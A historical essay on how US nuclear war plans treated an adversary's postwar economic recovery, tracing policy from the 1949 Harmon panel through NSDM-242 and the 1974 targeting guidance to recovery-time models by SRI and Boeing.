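# Targeting an Adversary's Postwar Recovery in Nuclear War Plans

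## What recovery targeting is, and how US plans treated industry before 1972

Recovery targeting, or counter-recovery targeting, means choosing nuclear targets to lengthen the time an enemy would need to regain its economic and military power after a nuclear war. The United States made this an explicit aim in 1974 guidance, but by 1980 US officials had given priority to other targets. The idea also bears on artificial intelligence. If a country with a long lead in AI could rebuild very fast with automated industry, its rivals might have reason to target whatever makes the rebuilding possible.

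Factories, refineries and power stations were on US target lists long before 1974. A planner might target a tank factory to help stop the current war, if it will last long enough for the missing tanks to matter. Other reasons are to punish the enemy, to deter it beforehand by threatening that punishment, or to keep it weak after the war. The weapon and aim point can be the same in each case, but the order of priority changes. A planner trying to stop an army would target fuel and ammunition first, while one thinking about the next twenty years would look for plants that equip other plants, such as makers of machine tools.

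### Basic terms

A counterforce attack strikes military targets, above all the enemy's nuclear weapons. A countervalue attack strikes what the enemy values apart from its forces, which in practice means cities and industry. Writers use "countervalue" loosely. Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of that strategist's writings, defines it as a strike at the civilian population, while the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, equates a "countervalue" attack on urban areas with an "economic" one. Recovery targeting is countervalue because of its targets, though most countervalue planners had no particular interest in recovery.

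A second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive an enemy's first strike. Assured destruction is the ability to inflict a set level of damage in a second strike, even under bad conditions. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, used this standard to decide how many weapons the United States needed. Typical figures were 30 percent of the Soviet population, 50 percent of industrial capacity and 150 cities (National Security Archive, 2018). These were minimums for sizing a force. An actual all-out attack would probably have destroyed far more, according to a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (reproduced by the Atomic Archive).

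Damage limitation means reducing harm to one's own country by destroying enemy weapons or using defenses, including civil defense. US planners hoped to limit some of the damage with preemptive attacks, launched on warning that a Soviet attack was imminent. Senior officers had doubts early on. In September 1963 General Leon Johnson told President Kennedy that the United States could do nothing to avoid unacceptable damage if nuclear war broke out.

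### Three measures of economic damage

The economic effect of an attack can be measured in at least three ways, which may give different results. Capacity destroyed is the share of plant, equipment or floor space that the attack destroys. Output lost over time is the total production the country loses until production returns to normal. Recovery time is the number of years the country takes to regain its former output, or its former rank among the powers.

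A simple calculation separates them. Suppose an attack destroys a share *d* of capacity, and output then grows at a steady rate *g* each year. The time needed to regain the old level is

T = ln(1 / (1 − d)) / ln(1 + g).

If the attack destroys 70 percent of capacity and output then grows by 5 percent a year, recovery takes about 25 years, and the country loses roughly ten years' worth of prewar production in the meantime. At 15 percent growth, recovery takes just under nine years and the country loses three and a half years' worth. At 30 percent, recovery takes less than five years and the country loses about two years' worth. The capacity destroyed is the same in each case, so a plan can score high on the first measure and low on the third if the survivors can rebuild quickly.

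How quickly survivors can rebuild depends on what is left. If the surviving 30 percent includes the machine-tool plants, some refineries and the people who can run them, growth may be fast. If one scarce input is gone, even undamaged factories may stop production. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) covered this problem for both superpowers. In its chapter on a large US attack on Soviet military and economic targets (also in the Atomic Archive copy), production falls further before it rises. Factories would run on their inventories and then close when supplies ran out, and transport would wind down as refining stopped and the military requisitioned the remaining fuel. A count of destroyed buildings omits these effects, as does the formula, which assumes that growth starts on the first day.

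Rank adds a complication because it depends on what happens to other countries. A country that loses 70 percent of its industry falls in rank if its rivals are intact. If its chief rival has also lost 70 percent, the two keep their positions relative to each other, but countries that stayed out of the war move up.

The standard example of fast recovery was the Soviet Union after 1945. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation (the Air Force's research contractor), pointed out that the Germans had occupied an area with 40 percent of the Soviet population and industry, and that the country had lost a third of its wealth. In Wohlstetter's summary of Kahn's passage, the country rebuilt in six years. Recovering from a one-third loss in six years requires growth of about 7 percent a year. At that rate, recovering from a 70 percent loss would take about 18 years.

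That war differed greatly from a nuclear one, because the Soviet losses came over several years, the government kept working, and a large part of the country was beyond the enemy's reach. Economists at RAND were nevertheless fairly hopeful about recovery from a nuclear attack. Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, expected a period of privation but concluded that the historical record gave no grounds for pessimism about ultimate recovery. By 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment was much less sure. It wrote that the speed of recovery, and even whether there would be one, raised questions that "seem to be beyond calculation" (Atomic Archive text). In its chapter on the United States, also at the Atomic Archive, the outcome depends partly on whether the survivors could organize themselves, which can't be determined by counting factories.

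Kahn was among the first to use recovery time as a measure of a war's outcome. *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960) lists long-term recuperation among the risks that leaders would weigh in deciding whether to go to war. In his book *On Thermonuclear War*, from the same year, a table headed "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States" pairs American deaths with the years the economy would need to recuperate.

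| Dead | Years to recuperate |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

Kahn argued that these outcomes differ and that a government should care which one it gets. Below the table, he asked whether the survivors would envy the dead. According to *Nuclear Philosopher*, a Washington Examiner review of a later book about him, he answered no, given adequate preparations. The preparations he had in mind included a very large civil defense program and underground factories.

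Kahn's figures deserve some caution because they stay close to half a year of recuperation for every million dead, rising a little in the last two rows. Such a regular pattern looks more like rounded judgment than the output of an economic model. Kahn was writing as a defender who wanted to shorten recuperation. An attacker could try to lengthen it, but a planner could not have chosen targets from the table because it counts people and leaves out industry.

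### US plans from 1949 to 1971

Recovery came up in official papers almost as soon as the United States had a plan for atomic war. In early 1949 that plan, TROJAN, called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on Soviet cities. A panel under Air Force Lieutenant General H. R. Harmon reviewed it and concluded that even a perfect attack would not bring about surrender. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr 2020) reports that the panel expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but thought further attacks would be necessary to prevent recovery. The panel still favored using the bomb early because it saw no other way to do serious damage quickly to the Soviet capacity to make war.

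The United States responded in the following years by building more bombs, but analysis of what they would do to the Soviet economy lagged behind. Bernard Brodie, a strategist who reviewed the Air Force's target list and reported on it in April 1951, later recalled that the planners had no worked-out strategy for destroying Soviet war-making power and expected the country to collapse.

The most complete target list now public is in a June 1956 study by the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, of the weapons it would need in 1959. The National Security Archive published the study, which is more than 800 pages long, in 2015. The study divides the war into two phases. In the first, SAC would attack Soviet air power, and the list includes more than 1,100 airfields. SAC wanted to hit air-power targets with hydrogen bombs of 1.7 to 9 megatons, exploding at ground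 level. If fighting continued, the second phase would be the "systematic destruction" of urban-industrial areas.

The list for this second phase named over 1,200 cities from East Germany to China. Moscow ranked first, with 179 aim points, and Leningrad second, with 145. In this phase SAC meant to use atomic bombs instead of hydrogen bombs, with yields of up to 160 kilotons, about eight times that of the Nagasaki bomb. The Moscow targets included plants making machine tools, cutting tools, oil-extraction equipment and penicillin, along with power grids, dams, railroad yards and shops that repaired railroad equipment. Each city also had aim points under the heading "population," a term the study did not explain.

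SAC chose the "basic industries" on that list because they contributed most to Soviet war-making. The choice fit an Air Force belief, older than the atomic bomb, that the loss of a few key points could bring down a whole industrial society. Destroying many of them would also have hindered recovery, since a country without machine tools or railroad repair shops would have great trouble rebuilding, but that effect would have been incidental to the aim of finishing the war.

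This reasoning was hard to reconcile with SAC's own expectation of a short war. According to Burr, its commander, General Curtis LeMay, said in a speech from the same period that he could not foresee a protracted war, or a need for large surface forces to clean up and police afterward. In a war of days or weeks, the output of a machine-tool plant would hardly affect the fighting. Destroying the plant could still punish the enemy or leave it weaker afterward, but SAC does not seem to have had either purpose clearly in mind when it planned.

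By the late 1950s Pentagon planners wanted to hit military and urban-industrial targets at the same time instead of in two phases, and in 1960 they built this into the first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the general US plan for nuclear war. The National Security Archive describes the plan's core as one massive strike on both kinds of target in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The Kennedy administration broke the single strike into five options. It also had planners provide withholds, sets of targets, such as a whole country, that a president can leave out of an attack.

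In June 1964 General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, circulated a review of the guidance behind the plan. Only the last of its five options, a retaliatory one, included cities and industry. In the text released by the National Security Archive, that option's purposes were to destroy the enemy's will and ability to wage war, to "remove the enemy from the category of a major industrial power" and to secure a postwar balance of power favorable to the United States. The last two concern the world after the war. The guidance therefore contained a very similar aim to targeting recovery, expressed in terms of the enemy's rank as an industrial power, ten years before recovery became an explicit aim.

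The Joint Staff measured success by physical destruction and deaths. It thought the objectives already in the guidance, including the destruction of 70 percent of industrial floor space, would be enough to end the Soviet Union as a "viable" society. China was harder because 84 percent of its people lived in the countryside. The staff said that killing 30 percent of China's population, or 212 million people, would take an exorbitant effort, since each weapon used after the thirty largest cities had been hit would achieve much less. It therefore proposed a lower standard for China: 30 cities, 30 percent of the urban population and half of industrial floor space. It also raised the possibility of making deaths the main measure for both countries and industrial damage a secondary one. As far as the released material shows, nobody specified how many years either country was to remain below its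 former rank.

The staff also had reason to keep industry in a separate option because the Soviets would have no reason to spare American cities if every US attack included Soviet ones. Soviet industry was thus partly a hostage, useful only while intact, and a president who spared it for that purpose would be postponing any plan to cripple the postwar Soviet economy. The guidance also ranked industry second to military targets. In 1969 only 11 percent of US strategic forces were assigned to urban-industrial targets.

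By then the guidance sorted targets into three tasks, which Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, sets out from documents of the Nixon years:

- ALPHA covered Soviet and Chinese strategic nuclear forces outside cities, together with the highest political and military control centers.
- BRAVO covered conventional forces outside cities, such as barracks and tactical airfields.
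- CHARLIE covered nuclear forces inside cities, as well as 70 percent of the urban-industrial sector.

Burr also gives the approximate size of each attack option in 1971. By then, one of the preemptive options included industry, which in 1964 had been a target only in a retaliatory option.

| Option | Tasks | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemptive | ALPHA | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Preemptive | ALPHA, BRAVO | 3,500 | 2,200 |
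| Preemptive | ALPHA, BRAVO, CHARLIE | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | ALPHA, BRAVO | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory | ALPHA, BRAVO, CHARLIE | 4,000 | 6,400 |

Adding CHARLIE to the preemptive attack took 700 more weapons and brought in 4,300 more installations, about six for each weapon. The planners needed nearly two weapons per installation for ALPHA targets alone. Many city targets were close together, so one warhead could cover several, while missile silos and airfields were scattered and often needed more than one. Some of the CHARLIE installations were military, so the figures do not show how many weapons industry alone required. Still, destroying a large share of an enemy's industry required only a small part of the arsenal.

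A National Security Council committee under Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, finished a long report on US strategy at the start of 1972. Burr writes that the committee found US forces could not destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear force, and so could not much limit the damage to the United States, but could damage 70 percent of the "war-supporting economic targets" in the Soviet Union and China. These findings made the favorable postwar balance of the 1964 guidance doubtful even if every weapon worked, since American industry would have been in ruins too. The meaning of the 70 percent figure had also changed, from floor space in 1964 to a share of the urban-industrial sector in the CHARLIE task and then to a share of economic targets. The speed of Soviet rebuilding would have depended heavily on which 30 percent survived, and none of the figures showed that.

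## 1972 to 1976: the United States makes delaying Soviet recovery a war aim

In January 1972, the month Kissinger's committee finished its report, the Pentagon set up a panel to review its plans for using its existing nuclear weapons. John S. Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, chaired the panel. Its draft went through an interagency study in 1973, became presidential policy in January 1974, and reached target planners as detailed guidance that April. By then, delaying the enemy's recovery was a stated purpose of the largest planned US attacks.

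### The Foster panel

The panel started from a Joint Chiefs policy paper, the National Strategic Targeting and Attack Policy, whose main ideas dated from the early 1960s. *US Policy for Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1972), a July summary of the panel's work, describes the old policy as seeking enough strategic superiority to end a nuclear war early and on favorable terms. The panel thought this was out of date. It concluded that in an all-out war with the Soviet Union, the United States could not be highly confident that striking Soviet weapons would significantly reduce the damage to American and allied cities.

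If the United States could not protect its cities by destroying Soviet weapons, it could protect them only if both sides held back. The panel therefore made controlling escalation its first priority. Early attacks would be small, and the United States would keep other weapons in reserve, aimed at things the Soviet leaders valued, to give those leaders a reason to stop. If the war became all-out anyway, the panel wanted the United States to come out in a better political, economic and military position than its enemy.

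This reasoning can be expressed as a ratio of American to Soviet power after the war. Attacks on Soviet missiles could raise the ratio by keeping more of the United States intact, but the panel had little faith in them. Attacks on Soviet industry would raise it by reducing Soviet power, and the United States had plenty of weapons for that.

The panel assumed that the rivalry would outlast the war and that surviving Soviet forces would continue to threaten the United States and its allies. It therefore called for destroying the political structure that controlled the enemy government, the economic resources critical to rapid recovery, and any surviving conventional and nuclear forces. It told Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird that the new policy would put more emphasis on targets chosen to maximize Soviet and Chinese recovery time. The old policy had focused heavily on Soviet nuclear forces.

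The aim went into the draft before anyone had worked out how to choose targets that would achieve it. The panel's list of further work included a study of the best targeting for keeping postwar Soviet and Chinese power low and recovery slow. The panel wanted to know, for example, how far careful selection could reduce the number of warheads needed. It thought some of the work on the list could take six months to a year.

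Foster was due to brief Kissinger on July 27, 1972. Kissinger's staff had already obtained a summary without Laird's approval, and they wrote notes for Kissinger, *HAK Talking Points DOD Strategic Targeting Study Briefing* (1972). According to Burr, Philip Odeen of the National Security Council staff probably drafted them. In the notes, the purpose of an all-out attack is to "minimize the enemy's residual military power and recovery capability", not just to destroy population and industry.

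The panel also proposed an order in which planners should assign weapons to targets. The order depended on whether US forces were retaliating from everyday readiness after losing weapons to a Soviet attack, or preempting from advanced alert, undamaged.

| Priority | Retaliation | Preemption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Urban, industrial, political and economic targets | Urban, industrial, political and economic targets |
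| 2 | Command and control | Nuclear forces, including hardened missile silos |
| 3 | Remaining conventional and nuclear forces, except hardened silos | Command and control |
| 4 | Hardened silos | Conventional forces |

Industry comes first in both columns, which rank targets by their priority in the assignment of weapons, not by the order in which the United States would have struck them. According to Kissinger's notes, industry would get the weapons most able to survive a long war, probably submarine missiles. In a preemptive attack, the United States would more likely strike Soviet nuclear forces at once and hold the submarine missiles back to deter the Soviets from attacking American cities. Silos drop to last place in retaliation, presumably because many would already be empty.

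Accounts of the old policy's priorities differ. The panel's summary ranks urban and industrial targets first under that policy too, and nuclear forces second, while Kissinger's notes reverse the order. The panel may have ranked targets by priority and Kissinger by the number of weapons assigned, since planners could have assigned weapons to industry first and still needed few of them. That would fit the small share of strategic forces assigned to such targets in 1969. If the panel's summary is right, its proposal kept industry first and gave planners a new reason to attack it.

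### From the panel to the president

In February 1973 Kissinger requested an interagency review under National Security Study Memorandum 169 (NSSM 169), and Foster chaired that as well. His group included officials from the CIA and the Joint Staff. Its *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, dated June 8, 1973, keeps the panel's two stages. The United States would first try to control escalation, and if that failed it would seek the strongest possible postwar position relative to other powers. The group noted that planners had often judged the outcome of a war by how many strategic weapons each side had left. Under the proposed policy they would also have to consider economies and governments.

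The working group listed conventional forces among the targets critical to recovery, along with the regime and its control apparatus and the most important urban and industrial resources. It included them because an army can, as well as fight, seize resources abroad and keep order at home while the country rebuilds. A Soviet army that occupied an undamaged neighbor and took its factories could shorten recovery as effectively as a surviving machine-tool plant.

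The threat to destroy these targets was meant to deter the Soviet Union before a war. During a limited war, the United States would spare them but keep them under threat, and it would destroy them if the war could not be contained. The group thought this approach would put pressure on what it took to be the three main power blocs in the Soviet Union and China (the political regime, the technocrats and the military) and deny an attacker any real gain.

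The group acknowledged that nobody was even highly confident of understanding what would deter the Soviet Union or China. It believed that the new threat would deter at least as well as the threat to population and industry that the public imagined. It also wanted public statements to match the war plans. The public thought that the United States aimed at people and factories, but most of the weapons had military targets, and officials did not say what the targets were. The group recommended emphasizing the "more humane and moral aspects" of the policy in public.

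In its report, the group expected substantial deaths whatever the planners' purpose, because people lived close to the political, economic and military targets. It recorded the question of whether a major attack under the new policy would have different results from one under the old. It also foresaw that the services might use the new aim to justify buying more weapons, since almost any Soviet force could play some part in recovery.

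Senior officials discussed the report on August 9, 1973, at a meeting of the Verification Panel, a National Security Council committee under Kissinger. A senior military officer said expanding the options could take up to two years. One reason, Burr reports from the minutes, was uncertainty about which targets planners had to destroy to "do the most damage". The Foster panel had asked for a study of nearly the same question a year earlier.

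The memorandum sent to Nixon in January 1974 was mostly about limited options, which Kissinger had wanted since 1969. The major attacks would remain in case escalation could not be controlled. Kissinger wrote in *Nuclear Policy* that their aim would change from the "wholesale destruction" of Soviet forces, people and industry to "inhibiting the early return of the Soviet Union to major power status". The attacks would also limit damage to the United States as far as feasible and leave it with a secure reserve force.

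Nixon signed the directive, National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), on January 17. Its purpose resembles that of the 1964 guidance, which aimed to end the enemy's status as a major industrial power. The word "early" made time part of the aim, though neither Kissinger's memorandum nor the guidance that followed set a number of years. Burr doubts that the change meant much in practice. He writes that if there was a meaningful difference between destroying people and destroying economic and political structures, Kissinger did not explain it. Kissinger did not want to emphasize the change. He told Nixon in his memorandum that departments would treat the policy as an evolution and that the guidance would stay secret.

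### The 1974 guidance to planners

Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger signed the first Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy (NUWEP) on April 3, 1974. Under the full text, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974), the objective in a general war that the United States has failed to contain is to maximize American political, economic and military power "relative to the enemy in the post-war period", so that the enemy cannot dominate.

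The working group had compared the United States with "other powers", while Schlesinger compared it only with the enemy. In a war that ruined both superpowers, the United States could succeed by Schlesinger's standard even if both countries fell behind those that had stayed out. NUWEP did not deal with this problem, but it did separate the plans for attacking the Soviet Union from those for attacking China. The Foster panel had found that the existing SIOP could not attack China without attacking the Soviet Union too.

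Schlesinger gave planners four objectives for the major attacks:

1. Destroy selected economic and military resources critical to the enemy's postwar recovery, whatever way the war began. The damage should bring "a decisive reduction" in the enemy's economic power and "prolong markedly" its recovery.
2. Destroy the political leadership, its means of control and the military command structure, so that the enemy could neither fight effectively nor control its own population.
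3. Destroy or neutralize the nuclear forces that threatened the United States and its allies, to help limit damage and to reduce the enemy's means of nuclear coercion.
4. Destroy or neutralize conventional forces, partly to deny the enemy access to resources outside its borders.

The wording of the objectives shows that recovery mattered most. Planners were to attack the leadership "to the extent necessary or practicable", and nuclear and conventional forces as far as the available weapons allowed. Only the recovery objective had no such qualification. Schlesinger kept the panel's distinction between forces on everyday alert that had already taken losses and forces on advanced alert that had not. In each case planners had to assign enough weapons to one objective first, then spread the rest over the other three in an order that depended on the case. The working group's report had already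 ranked Soviet intercontinental missiles last in a US second strike and higher in a first strike.

There were two major options for attacking each country. One covered only military targets, including those in Eastern Europe in the Soviet case. The other added the urban, industrial, political and economic resources needed for recovery. The added Soviet targets were all in the Soviet Union, although Polish or Czechoslovak factories could also have helped it rebuild. Preventing Soviet troops from bringing in goods from Eastern Europe after the war would have depended on the attack on conventional forces.

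A president could leave all urban targets out of the military-only options. Schlesinger defined an urban target as one in a city of at least 100,000 people, or near enough that attacking it would do moderate damage to 10 percent or more of the city's residential floor space. Most of the smaller selected options ruled out urban targets in advance or let a president withhold them. One of these options applied the recovery idea on a small scale by targeting China's nuclear forces along with "the means necessary for rebuilding this threat", such as nuclear production plants and weapons laboratories. Slowing that rebuilding is easier than slowing the recovery of a whole economy, since a nuclear weapons program depends on a limited number of specialized sites.

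### The criteria for industry

NUWEP's annex explains how planners were to attack the Soviet and Chinese economies. The stated purpose is again to minimize the two countries' postwar power and prolong their recovery. To achieve it, the Office of the Secretary of Defense required planners to do at least four things:

1. Inflict moderate damage on facilities making up about 70 percent of each country's war-supporting economic base.
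2. Assign at least one weapon to an industrial facility in each of the top 250 Soviet urban areas and the top 125 Chinese ones, ranked by economic worth.
3. Assign at least one weapon to major centers of government.
4. Neutralize any other targets critical to recovery, including military ones.

In US manuals on weapons effects, a building with "moderate damage" needs major repairs before it can serve its purpose again, while one with "severe damage" needs almost complete reconstruction. Moderate damage is a sensible standard for stopping production during a war, because a plant under repair makes nothing. But a country's recovery depends heavily on how long the repairs take.

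The recovery formula in the previous section shows roughly how much. If 70 percent of capacity is gone for good and output then grows by 5 percent a year, regaining the old level takes about 25 years. If half of the damaged capacity can be repaired, the permanent loss is 35 percent, and recovery at the same growth rate takes about nine years, plus the time for the repairs. Both attacks meet the 70 percent criterion. With few builders, little steel and no spare machinery, major repairs might be almost as slow as new construction, but NUWEP did not require planners to estimate how long repairs would take.

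The other important term is "damage expectancy," which NUWEP defines as the average damage an attack would achieve if the United States repeated it many times. Suppose a warhead has an 80 percent chance of reaching its target and exploding properly and, if it does, an 85 percent chance of doing the required damage. Its damage expectancy is 0.80 × 0.85, or 68 percent. If a second, independent warhead has the same odds, the chance that both fail is 0.32 × 0.32, so the damage expectancy rises to about 90 percent. A third would raise it to about 97 percent.

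Schlesinger set a normal ceiling of 90 percent for each aim point. In this example, planners could assign two warheads but not a third, which would add only 7 percentage points and might be more useful against another target. They also had to count damage from weapons aimed at neighboring points in the same attack. The ceiling had exceptions, mainly for shorter-range weapons that commanders needed to hit targets quickly. Planners had to assign at least one warhead to each major nuclear-force target, such as an intercontinental missile site, even if the warhead was unlikely to do lasting damage.

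Such a ceiling makes it hard to shut down an entire industry. If a country has ten plants making an essential product, and an attack has an independent 90 percent chance of knocking out each one, the chance of knocking out all ten is only about 35 percent, so at least one would usually survive. Whether that matters depends on how much one plant can supply and how quickly people could build more like it. Average damage across the whole economy does not measure either.

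Burr notes that planners also based the official damage expectancy figures on blast alone, though nuclear explosions over cities normally start large fires. Fire would probably have made the actual destruction worse than the plan predicted, possibly turning much of the moderate damage into severe damage. Leaving out fire also made it harder to know how long an attack would delay recovery.

Schlesinger kept the 70 percent figure from earlier plans but applied it to a "war-supporting economic base". The guidance did not show that the industries most important to a war were also the most important to rebuilding. Steel and oil refining would be important to both, but ammunition plants would matter much less for rebuilding. A cement works might help a country rebuild far more than it helped an army in a war of a few weeks.

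The rule about urban areas fits the recovery aim even less well. It required a weapon for every city on the list, at least 375 across two countries, even if a city made little that others could not. A planner looking for a few scarce inputs might instead have put several weapons on one region and ignored dozens of less important cities. At least 125 of the weapons would go to Chinese cities. The number of Chinese cities had grown since 1964, when the Joint Staff proposed a standard of only 30. In 1971 a maximum attack on China, including its military targets, had called for about 600 weapons.

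Schlesinger had therefore stated his aim in terms of time, but his criteria mostly in terms of damaged facilities and numbers of cities. He also required planners to cover other targets critical to recovery, which left room for a more selective approach, but they would first have had to identify those targets.

### Population and the 1975 target study

NUWEP also dropped population as a stated target. The 1956 list had aim points for population, and later SIOPs had still targeted the urban labor force to some extent. Schlesinger wrote that the policy was not intended to target "civilian population per se", and planners could not choose homes as objective targets. He acknowledged, however, that attacks meeting the criteria might do substantial damage to homes and people.

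NSDM-242 had also ordered a study of which Soviet and Chinese targets were critical to postwar power and recovery. Brigadier General Welch directed the analysis, using material from the Joint Chiefs and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the results were ready for the secretary's review in late January 1975. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *NSDM 242 Targeting Study* (1975) describes identifying the targets as the first of two steps. The second, already under way, was for war planners to assign weapons to them.

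The covering papers show that the recovery aim did little to limit planners' choices or help them decide how large an attack was enough. Targets varied in importance, so there was "room for considerable judgment" in deciding how many to cover. Existing forces could meet the objective, and so could forces within the ceilings on missiles and bombers that President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev had agreed at Vladivostok two months earlier. More accurate and more powerful weapons would meet it better by covering more targets, but smaller forces could still meet it by covering fewer. The working group had worried that the recovery aim would increase demands for weapons, but the study could equally be used to argue for cuts.

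The office suggested that the new wording on population could clarify the public record and "reduce the moral onus" on US nuclear doctrine. It conceded that many people would still die because they lived near the political, economic and military targets, unless the Soviets or Chinese evacuated their cities. Evacuation is one case in which the new rule might have saved many lives, though fallout would still have reached many evacuees. Unlike planners trying to kill workers, planners aiming at factories would have had no reason to attack workers who had moved to the countryside.

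The study predicted that the list of targets would differ from the old one but that the total number of aim points would not change materially. This is strong evidence that the new policy did not make the attack smaller or noticeably more selective. Planners could still have replaced one set of factories with another, but government censors removed the target numbers and categories from the released copy, so the extent of any replacement is unknown.

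Other parts of the policy probably changed the plans more. Planners had new rules for dividing weapons among targets, and they had to plan for separate attacks on the Soviet Union and China and for a secure reserve force. Leadership and conventional forces had been on earlier target lists, but attacks on them now had a defined role in preventing recovery as well as in the fighting. The surviving evidence mostly suggests that the attack on industry stayed much the same but was given a new justification. Planners had been aiming to damage 70 percent of industry for a decade, and the new criteria kept that figure.

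The first war plan based on the guidance, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976. In May 1977, the Joint Chiefs urged the new Carter administration to keep NSDM-242 and repeated its objective of maximizing US power relative to the enemy after the war. But the benefits they cited in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Doctrine* were better planning for limited attacks, a more flexible response for the president and support for NATO strategy. Three years later, Carter's own directive dropped recovery targets as a priority (National Security Archive, 2012).

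## 1973 to 1987: attempts to calculate how long recovery would take

Nobody could tell from the 70 percent criterion in the 1974 guidance whether the Soviet Union would need five years or fifty to rebuild. Between 1973 and 1987, several groups tried to estimate recovery times for one superpower or the other. Their estimates ranged from two years to no recovery at all, largely because the groups modeled the economy differently.

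### Growth models and bottleneck models

The simplest model is the growth formula from the first section, which treats an economy as a single stock of capacity. With growth compounding continuously, *s* for the share of capacity that survives and *g* for the growth rate, it becomes

T = ln(1 / s) / g.

If 30 percent of capacity survives, recovery takes 24 years at 5 percent growth and 12 years at 10 percent.

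Each halving of the surviving capacity adds 14 years to recovery at 5 percent growth, or seven years at 10 percent. Halving the growth rate doubles the recovery time. For a country with 30 percent of its capacity left, a fall in growth from 10 percent to 5 percent delays recovery as much as losing another 70 percent of what remains. An attacker who wanted to delay recovery would therefore have reason to look for targets whose destruction would slow growth.

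Growth in these models comes mainly from investment. Suppose each extra dollar of yearly output requires two dollars of new capital. Ignoring wear and tear, a country that invests a fifth of its output grows by 10 percent a year, and one that invests a tenth grows by 5 percent. A rich country can spare a fifth of its output. But if output has fallen by 70 percent and most of the people are still alive, they may need nearly all of what is left for food and heat.

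The other basic model assumes that production needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so the scarcest input limits output:

Y = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ).

Here *x* is the available amount of each input and *a* is the amount needed for one unit of output. Economists estimate the *a* terms from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others.

Suppose an attack leaves a country with 92 percent of its factories but only 5 percent of its fuel. Under the growth formula, with 5 percent growth, the country recovers from its factory losses in 20 months. In the fixed-proportions model, output drops to 5 percent and stays there until the fuel supply returns, and most of the undamaged factories stand idle.

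The fixed-proportions model tends to exaggerate shortages because people in a real economy can give up pleasure driving, draw on stocks or burn coal in place of oil, although some of these changes take years. The growth model leaves shortages out.

*Nuclear Crash* (Sastry, Romm and Tsipis, 1987), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), cites a 1974 input-output analysis for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in which a 10 percent cut in the capacity of iron and steel foundries and forges led to a shortfall of over 40 percent in "final demand", meaning goods for households, government and other final buyers. This can't be a 40 percent fall in the output of the whole economy, because the reduced supply would be enough if every user of castings cut back by 10 percent. The larger figure probably comes from letting other industries take their usual supply first, so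 that the whole shortage falls on final buyers.

Inventories delay the effect of a bottleneck. Sidney Winter, a RAND analyst, told a House subcommittee in 1961 that survivors would race to restart production of necessities before their stocks ran out. If they failed, the economy could enter a "spiral of cumulative disorganization" and settle at a much lower level. A plain growth model cannot produce this outcome because economic output in such a model only rises.

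Both basic models also leave out the institutions an economy depends on, such as banks and courts. Neither model accounts for the loss of skilled people, the burden of caring for the sick, the end of foreign trade, or workers who stay away because they see no point in coming. Both assume that the enemy attacks only once.

### A model that could only recover

In January 1973 the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) completed a study of American and Soviet recovery for the US Army. It used an input-output model with 15 sectors and assumed, as in the example above, that an extra dollar of output required two dollars of capital. According to Sastry and colleagues, who reviewed the study, the simulated attacks on the United States used between 4 and 20 percent of the Soviet arsenal. The simulated economy recovered fully within 15 years in every case.

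The SRI researchers had written that steady growth after the first two years was "built into the models". They thought this was realistic because a firm government would suppress the usual political and economic disturbances. Sastry and colleagues doubted that a government could do this after as many as 1,250 megatons had exploded on its territory. They also objected that a model designed to show recovery could not help a planner determine whether recovery would happen.

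The SRI team also modeled a 250-megaton attack on oil refining. American output fell to 24 percent of its former level in the first year and 22 percent in the second, then jumped to 61 percent in the third and reached 94 percent in the fifth. The jump occurred because the team assumed that replacing lost capital takes two years, so nearly all the refineries restarted at once. The model didn't account for transport bottlenecks, although builders would have had to replace the refineries during a severe fuel shortage.

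SRI's researchers reasonably called their results upper limits on recovery. The refinery case shows that a bottleneck could cut output by more than three-quarters even in a model that otherwise favored recovery. The quick rebound afterward depended entirely on the two-year figure.

### Boeing's buried machines

In 1975, the Boeing Aerospace Company began studying ways to protect industrial machinery from nuclear attack. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977) reproduces the resulting report, *Industrial Survival and Recovery After Nuclear Attack*, and the November 1976 testimony of Thomas K. Jones, the Boeing manager who presented it. Jones had previously advised the US delegation at the strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union.

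Boeing's engineers adapted methods from Soviet civil defense manuals for a company plant in Auburn, Washington. They proposed packing each machine in foam plastic or metal shavings and covering it with soil. The packing would absorb shock, and the soil would form an arch that carried the blast pressure around the machine.

They tested the method on October 6, 1976, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, in an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT. A large grinding machine was only slightly dented by a pressure of 200 pounds per square inch. About 5 pounds per square inch is enough to destroy most houses. A small motorcycle buried where the pressure reached 600 pounds per square inch started after about five minutes of cranking, and someone drove it away. Mechanical calculators packed without the metal shavings, or under too little soil, did badly. Jones concluded that a well-protected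 machine could survive 2,000 feet from a one-megaton explosion.

The tests are good evidence that a buried machine can survive blast, but Boeing's recovery estimates depended on much more than that. Jones told the committee that the Soviet Union could recover from a full US retaliatory attack in two to four years, while the United States would need about 12 years.

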